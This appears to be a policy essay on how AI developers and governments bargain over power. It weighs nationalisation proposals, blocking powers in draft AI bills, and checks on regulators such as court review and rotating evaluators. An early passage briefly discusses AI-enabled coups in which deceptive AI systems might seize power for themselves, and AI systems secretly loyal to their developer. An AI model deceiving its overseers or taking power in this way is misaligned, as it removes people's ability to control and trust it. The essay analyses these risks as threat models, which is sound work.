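- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into other computers.

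Specifying what the AI should do instead is hard. Officials have legitimate authority, so a system that ignored their instructions would be useless. A system that obeyed only lawful instructions would still have to decide what was lawful, perhaps using false information from the person giving the order. Anthropic's objection to "all lawful uses" of Claude in surveillance raised a similar problem.

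A ruler would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the forum LessWrong pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily also use people to keep the AI under control. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They think a coup carried out with deceptive AI might last only until the AI systems took power for themselves. This risk could deter a careful ruler, but probably not one who believed the systems were loyal.

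AI staff would probably give a regulator more power over firms but less autonomy. An agency could inspect every company continuously at little cost and wouldn't need experienced officials like MITI's, so even a new agency could become strong quickly. But it would lose the people who might resist the president. It would also depend on a developer for its workforce, and if the AI systems were secretly loyal to that developer, the developer could control its own regulator. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers, which would be impossible if there were only one AI project.

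### What the companies still have

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) objects to treating states and AI companies as opponents in a contest that only one can win. It describes four kinds of action: states can strengthen or restrict companies, and companies can strengthen or undermine states. Anthropic's dealings with the Department of War included all four in about a year, through the large agreement, the military's use of Claude, the company's refusal, and the attempted boycott.

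They acknowledge that their framework doesn't measure how much power each side gains. It also treats the state as a single actor, so it can't show whether a restriction strengthens Commerce, the president or the army, and the claim about Japan depends on that distinction.

Singh and Reuel list lobbying and threats to move abroad among the ways companies resist regulation. A threat to move is serious for a small country such as Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of national output in 2024. The threat is weaker against the United States, because a developer would have to move its staff and find new data centres, and the Commerce Department might treat sending the model abroad as an export.

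Technical knowledge probably protects the companies better than the threat to leave. OpenAI did not disclose the size, training data or training method of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. An official who wants to test such a model needs the company's cooperation, and may need its engineers to explain the results. Private testers don't remove this dependence. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that sold training data to developers, as an outside tester. Four months later Meta bought nearly half of Scale. This shows how hard it is to find experts with no interest in the outcome, though it does not show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

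Foreign competitors give the regulator more to lose from a refusal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Singh and Reuel report that it performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost, despite American controls on chips. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, so anyone with suitable computers could run it, and no agency could recall it. If Commerce holds back an American model, some customers can switch to a model like R1. That gives officials a reason to avoid a long dispute, as the prospect of American trade restrictions gave MITI a reason to accept Mitsubishi's deal with Chrysler. R1 does not give the American developer a better alternative, however, because the developer loses those customers too.

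Weak security could also increase the state's involvement in AI companies. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the security standard for stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign intelligence services. A developer that needs the government's help to protect its models would find it hard to refuse officials access to them.

### Should the public own the developers?

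Some people would replace regulation with ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of their profits.

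Adam Thierer, in the R Street article, opposes all of this. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would use broad taxes and general regulation instead. He counts shares and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation. There is some support for this, since a 1 percent state stake in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary came with a board seat.

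The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), wants the government to take the AI companies without paying for them. He calls this a question of sovereignty because a few owners control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone, and outsiders can't see what happens inside the laboratories. He rejects the example of France, which paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He also criticises a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful.

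Belfield thinks nationalisation is unlikely because of its cost, which Ackerman's plan would avoid. Half of Anthropic alone would cost $1 trillion at the $2 trillion value the company hopes for. But the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act as leverage. Even on Hastings-Woodhouse's broad reading, the Act would let the government monopolise the chips rather than take ownership of any company, though that might achieve a similar result.

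The best precedent for Ackerman's proposal would be the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which an elected Congress created a public monopoly over a dangerous technology. But Congress had hardly any private investors to dispossess. Park's seizure of Korean bank shares and Russia's seizure of Yukos are closer to what Ackerman proposes, and in both cases no legislature could stop the ruler who took the property. Most of Yukos ended up with Rosneft, not under the popular control that Ackerman wants.

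To support his argument, Thierer needs a case in which officials would have prevented something valuable. Honda is a good one, because MITI's plan would have kept it out of the car industry. The early nuclear industry is less useful to him, since private companies left the government to pay for the Shippingport reactor. American drug regulation also complicates his preferred alternative. The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962 even though the government owned no drug companies, so general regulation can discourage innovation too.

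Public ownership would not remove the need to bargain either. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its plants and still depended on General Electric and Union Carbide to run them. A government that owned half of a developer would also lose money whenever its regulators delayed a product.

### What would tip the balance

The bargaining model shows which of these changes would help an agency most. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model, and a deal with the agency is worth 100 in total. The developer takes its share as profit, and the agency takes its share as safety tests, access to the model or limits on who can use it. Without a deal, the developer can at first earn 60 from older models and from customers the agency can't reach, while the agency gets nothing.

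| Situation | Developer without a deal | Agency without a deal | Agency's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Agency can turn to a second developer | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Same, and its order covers every customer | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| Order covers every customer, but many switch to foreign models | 20 | −30 | 25 |
| One national project that depends on state chips | 0 | −60 | 20 |
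| Same, but AI lets the state continue without the developer's staff | 0 | −10 | 45 |

A second developer raises the agency's share from 20 to 35. Hegseth used this kind of leverage when he told Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from". Greater wealth does not necessarily protect the developer, because if the value of the deal and the developer's other earnings both double, the agency still gets a fifth of the total. A developer's income protects it only if the developer can keep earning that income without the agency's consent.

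Merging the developers into one project does not change the agency's share in this example. The developer loses everything it could earn alone, but the government loses its other suppliers, and a breakdown would stop the whole national programme. With different numbers, the agency could gain or lose, depending on which side would suffer more from a breakdown.

The last row adds Davidson and colleagues' argument. If the state already has a copy of the model, and AI can do most of the work of improving it, the state loses much less from a dispute with the developer. The state's share rises from 20 to 45, mainly because the developer's employees have lost the power to stop the project by leaving. Whoever controls the AI that replaces them would gain that power, and that could easily be the president rather than the agency.

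## Rules that keep a strong AI regulator in check

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay calling for limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to let the government stop companies from training or releasing a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month and promised to make AI legislation a priority. An agency that could stop any model would have at least as much power over its industry as MITI had through its control of foreign currency, so it matters who could restrain the agency.

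### Who could block a model, and on what grounds

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of a future law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing" of the whole field. Two would let the government block a model.

The first is that government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under a passage Stanton (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a model's commercial release, or its training or use inside the company, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or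 secret. In that passage he doesn't say who would hear an appeal. Companies can usually challenge an agency's final decision in federal court, but Congress could narrow that right.

The pacing power is broader. According to Hot Air, whose summary is hostile but detailed, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests giving this job to the Commerce Department's testing centre. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and would let the agency lengthen the wait.

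Altman and Brockman are much vaguer about institutions in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that limits on AI should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They don't say who would set the thresholds, enforce them or hear appeals, and they leave "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

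One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that on average gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A regulator that relied on this measure would depend on the companies to tell it when they had crossed a threshold.

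Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that autumn that is far narrower than Amodei's essay. Under the bill, only Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senators from both parties were negotiating another bill, described in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

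| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for blocking | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | A government agency | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold crossed without the required safeguards | A defined administrative process |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | Nobody named | A threshold crossed without sufficient safeguards | None named |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A judge rules before any block |
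| Senate negotiators' bill | The government | A model it considers unsafe | The company can challenge the block in federal court |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, partly explained why the company's bill differs from its chief executive's views. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the ideas in Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September, were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law.

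### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, responded to Amodei on X the day the essay appeared: "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August he had called Amodei's plans a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, because he expected models to queue for their tests.

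His most specific complaint is about which companies the rules would cover. Anthropic's draft counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his point that leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. California and New York both set their line at 10²⁶. Testing and reporting cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small companies more. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this in 2018, saying that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply with new rules, while one just starting out might struggle (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

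Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A framework that Anthropic published in June offers some evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covered only developers that passed the 10²⁵ computing threshold and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with a large model and $50 million in revenue would be exempt. If the final bill keeps the money test, Sacks's complaint is much weaker. If it relies on computing alone, he is probably right, because that much computing gets cheaper every year and the rules would reach smaller and smaller companies.

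Sacks also argues that the companies don't need a law. In September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, since they led the field and could already be sued if their products caused harm. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he objected to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Amodei answers that one reckless company would be enough to endanger the public. He adds, in passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with a new law should not protect a company from being sued. This answers Sacks's objection about liability, although a jury might still treat government approval as a sign that the company had been careful.

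Nobody can yet show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is no policy that the companies have turned away from the public interest. The blocking rule in Anthropic's draft would also make it difficult to block anyone's model, which is an odd choice for a company that wants a regulator to hold back its competitors. The costs of testing and reporting are better evidence for Sacks's view.

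Other critics think Anthropic wanted a weak regulator. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi suspects that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it wants enforcement against everyone. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, quoted in the same post, argues more sympathetically that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers, because they are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had good reason to think of this risk after Commerce's export letter in June.

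### The opposite fear

Sacks has described a different danger. On a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department that had to approve every frontier model, and that officials would use this power to make companies suppress opinions the government disliked.

In his first scenario, a captured regulator serves the largest companies, approving Anthropic's models quickly and burdening its smaller competitors. In his second, the regulator dominates the largest companies and can demand things from Anthropic that have nothing to do with safety, and Anthropic has more to lose by refusing than a start-up does. The same power to block models could produce either result, or both if an agency protected obedient companies from new competitors, much as Park's government in South Korea gave cheap credit to the businesses that built what he wanted.

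Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, raised two objections to Amodei's essay within hours, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises them. He argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules, and that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI without explaining how to control the officials who could shut it down.

A rule that protects companies from officials may leave the public less protected from the companies, so each of the usual safeguards has to be judged on both effects.

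### Several regulators with overlapping authority

A second regulator can restrain the first by approving what the first has unreasonably refused, or by acting when the first does nothing. Some AI proposals would rule this out. Anthropic's draft bars every agency except Commerce from halting a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, gives enforcement to a single under secretary of Commerce and overrides state laws. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could. Under the proposal in Amodei's essay, states could still set stricter rules than the federal ones.

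But adding an agency does not always help the companies. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security suspend AI products. A developer that had satisfied Commerce would then have to satisfy Homeland Security too.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes checks beyond government agencies. It treats the most advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, next to people, the state and companies, and borrows from federalism the idea that each centre should limit the others. Under this approach, the company and the public could challenge a blocking order, and officials might use one AI system to check the tests of another. But the value of a check depends on the checker's independence, so an agency that inspects a developer using that developer's own model does not get a second opinion.

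American banking has the best evidence on what happens when two regulators apply the same rules. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At many of these banks, the two supervisors alternate inspections, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Each rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Each bank faced both on a schedule it had not chosen, so a systematic difference in ratings had to come from the examiners, not from weaker banks preferring one supervisor. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans, more capital and lower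 profits under federal examiners.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government's aid. This part of the evidence is weaker, because those states may have differed in other ways. Agarwal and his co-authors attribute the leniency mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy, and partly to the officials having fewer resources. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

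The banks in this study could not avoid the stricter examiner, but other banks could do so by changing their charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Fees from the banks they supervised funded both agencies. The thrift office received between 12 and 15 percent of its income from one bank, Washington Mutual. That bank collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the thrift office in 2010 and made it harder for troubled banks to switch charters.

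The *Washington Post* found in 2009 that at least 30 banks had escaped federal action since 2000 by moving to state supervision. But switching may not have caused the disasters. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before it switched regulators, and the economist Richard Rosen found little sign that switches between 1983 and 1999 made banks riskier. Competition between regulators may do little harm in ordinary years but a lot during a boom, when the banks with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch. For AI, the safer lesson is that a developer should not choose which agency examines it, and that no agency should depend on one developer's fees.

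### Licensed private evaluators

Private evaluators could supply expertise that the government lacks. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors and wants them to have almost the same access as employees. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the results.

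That condition does not remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator on a fixed fee still wants next year's contract, and a developer that can choose its evaluator can shop around, as Countrywide did. Sacks says that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. He may be exaggerating, but few people can do this work, and many of them have worked with one another.

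An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a partial remedy. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories polluted less.

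Congress could easily copy the random assignment and the common fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a chimney's emissions have a correct value, while two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Evaluators can also fall under the agency's control. If Commerce can withdraw an evaluator's registration, the evaluator has reason to find whatever Commerce expects, just as hospital review boards had reason to be strict when the FDA could disqualify them. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, too. In his post on the second essay, thezvi reports that evaluators already working inside AI companies have not seen everything employees see, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

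### Court review of blocking orders

The two versions of court review in Congress differ in who has to wait. Under the Senate plan, the government blocks the model and the company then sues, losing sales during the case at no loss to the agency. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until Commerce convinces a judge to block it, so delay hurts the agency and anyone the model might harm.

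Court review after the fact was too slow to help Anthropic in June 2026, when it accepted the Commerce Department's conditions before any court had ruled. Anthropic's case against the Department of War took nearly six months to reach a judgment in California.

Review beforehand has a different weakness, because the agency may struggle to prove its case. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading developers have disclosed so far did not cause widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge would have to predict harm on a scale that none of these incidents reached, probably from secret evidence, and could easily refuse until it was too late. Federal judges already have an option between the two versions. They can grant a temporary order within hours without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

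Either version protects large companies better than small ones. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once, whereas a start-up with one product might run out of money before its first hearing.

### Reports to the legislature

Congress can't restrain an agency if it doesn't know what the agency is doing. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for it to find out. Legislators can routinely inspect an agency's work ("police patrols") or wait for someone to complain ("fire alarms"). They usually prefer to wait for complaints, which takes less effort. But a developer that accepts an improper demand may not complain, because it will need the same officials' approval for its next model.

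A useful reporting rule would cover informal requests as well as formal orders. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to, and a list of blocking orders would not have included that request. The agency could report every condition it asks a developer to accept, and share secret details with a committee in closed session.

Information alone does not make legislators impartial either, as the record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows. They may also be unable to act on what they learn. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an agency's decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who had directed the agency to misuse its power would almost certainly veto it.

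### Expiry dates

A power with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so officials have to defend their record at regular intervals. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. After that, states could act again if the federal rules proved weak.

If the federal agency's powers expired but the ban on state laws did not, nobody would regulate the developers. They would then gain from a deadlock in Congress, and could ask for concessions in return for supporting renewal. Drug companies already have a similar opportunity every five years, when the law that authorizes the FDA's fees comes up for renewal.

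Renewal can also become automatic, so a time limit restrains an agency only when someone else has to approve the extension. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency declared by the president ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, because it starts at 60 to 90 days but the agency it empowers could make it longer.

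### Separating promotion from regulation

An agency responsible for an industry's growth has a reason to overlook the industry's dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict until Congress split it in 1974. The Commerce Department has it now, because it promotes American exports and technology while its testing centre looks for risks in the models American companies want to sell. The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator in that department too.

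Amodei has held up the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI, but its history shows that formally separating regulation from promotion can achieve little. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal airline crash. The agency still relied on Boeing employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, because Boeing had the engineers and changing the agency's legal duties could not fix that. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

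Separation can also make a regulator too cautious. An agency that handles only safety takes the blame when a dangerous model gets through, but hears little from people who would have benefited from a model it stopped. It may also lose political allies, as the nuclear regulator did when Congress abolished the Joint Committee.

### One blocked release, under one regulator and under two

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day, and a single agency, A, blocks it. Agency A reasonably demands that the developer stop the model from helping users break into computer networks, which would cost $50 million. It also demands, probably unlawfully, that the developer stop the model from criticising a government policy, which would cost $100 million in lost customers.

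The developer makes the security fix and considers suing over the political demand. Its lawyers give it an 80 percent chance of winning, but the model would stay blocked for the 60 days the case takes. Suing would cost $600 million in lost sales, plus a 20 percent chance of having to pay the $100 million anyway, for an expected cost of $620 million. Giving in costs $100 million, so the developer gives in to a demand that a court would probably have struck down. Suing is cheaper only if the court rules in less than eight days, which is shorter than even the 14-day limit on a temporary order.

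If the developer can instead choose a second agency, B, which cares only about security, it goes to B, makes the fix and avoids A's political demand. But if B depends on fees and wants to attract developers, it may stop insisting on the fix, in which case rivalry has removed the safeguard as well as the abuse. If the developer needs approval from both agencies, it must still make the fix, but it also faces A's political demand, and B can add a demand of its own.

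The choice also affects honest mistakes. Suppose each of two agencies recognises 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Two agencies, either can block | 99 percent | 19 percent |
| Two agencies, both must agree to block | 81 percent | 1 percent |

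If both agencies read the same evaluator's report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the results will be closer to those of a single agency. If B becomes lenient and recognises only half of the dangerous models, only 45 percent of them would be blocked under a rule that both agencies must agree to block a model.

Rotation, as in the bank study, avoids some of these problems. If A and B take turns and the developer can't choose between them, B gains nothing by being lenient, and the developer faces A's political demand only on every other release. The developer can then show a judge that B approved a similar model without that demand, which makes it harder for A to claim that the demand was necessary for safety.
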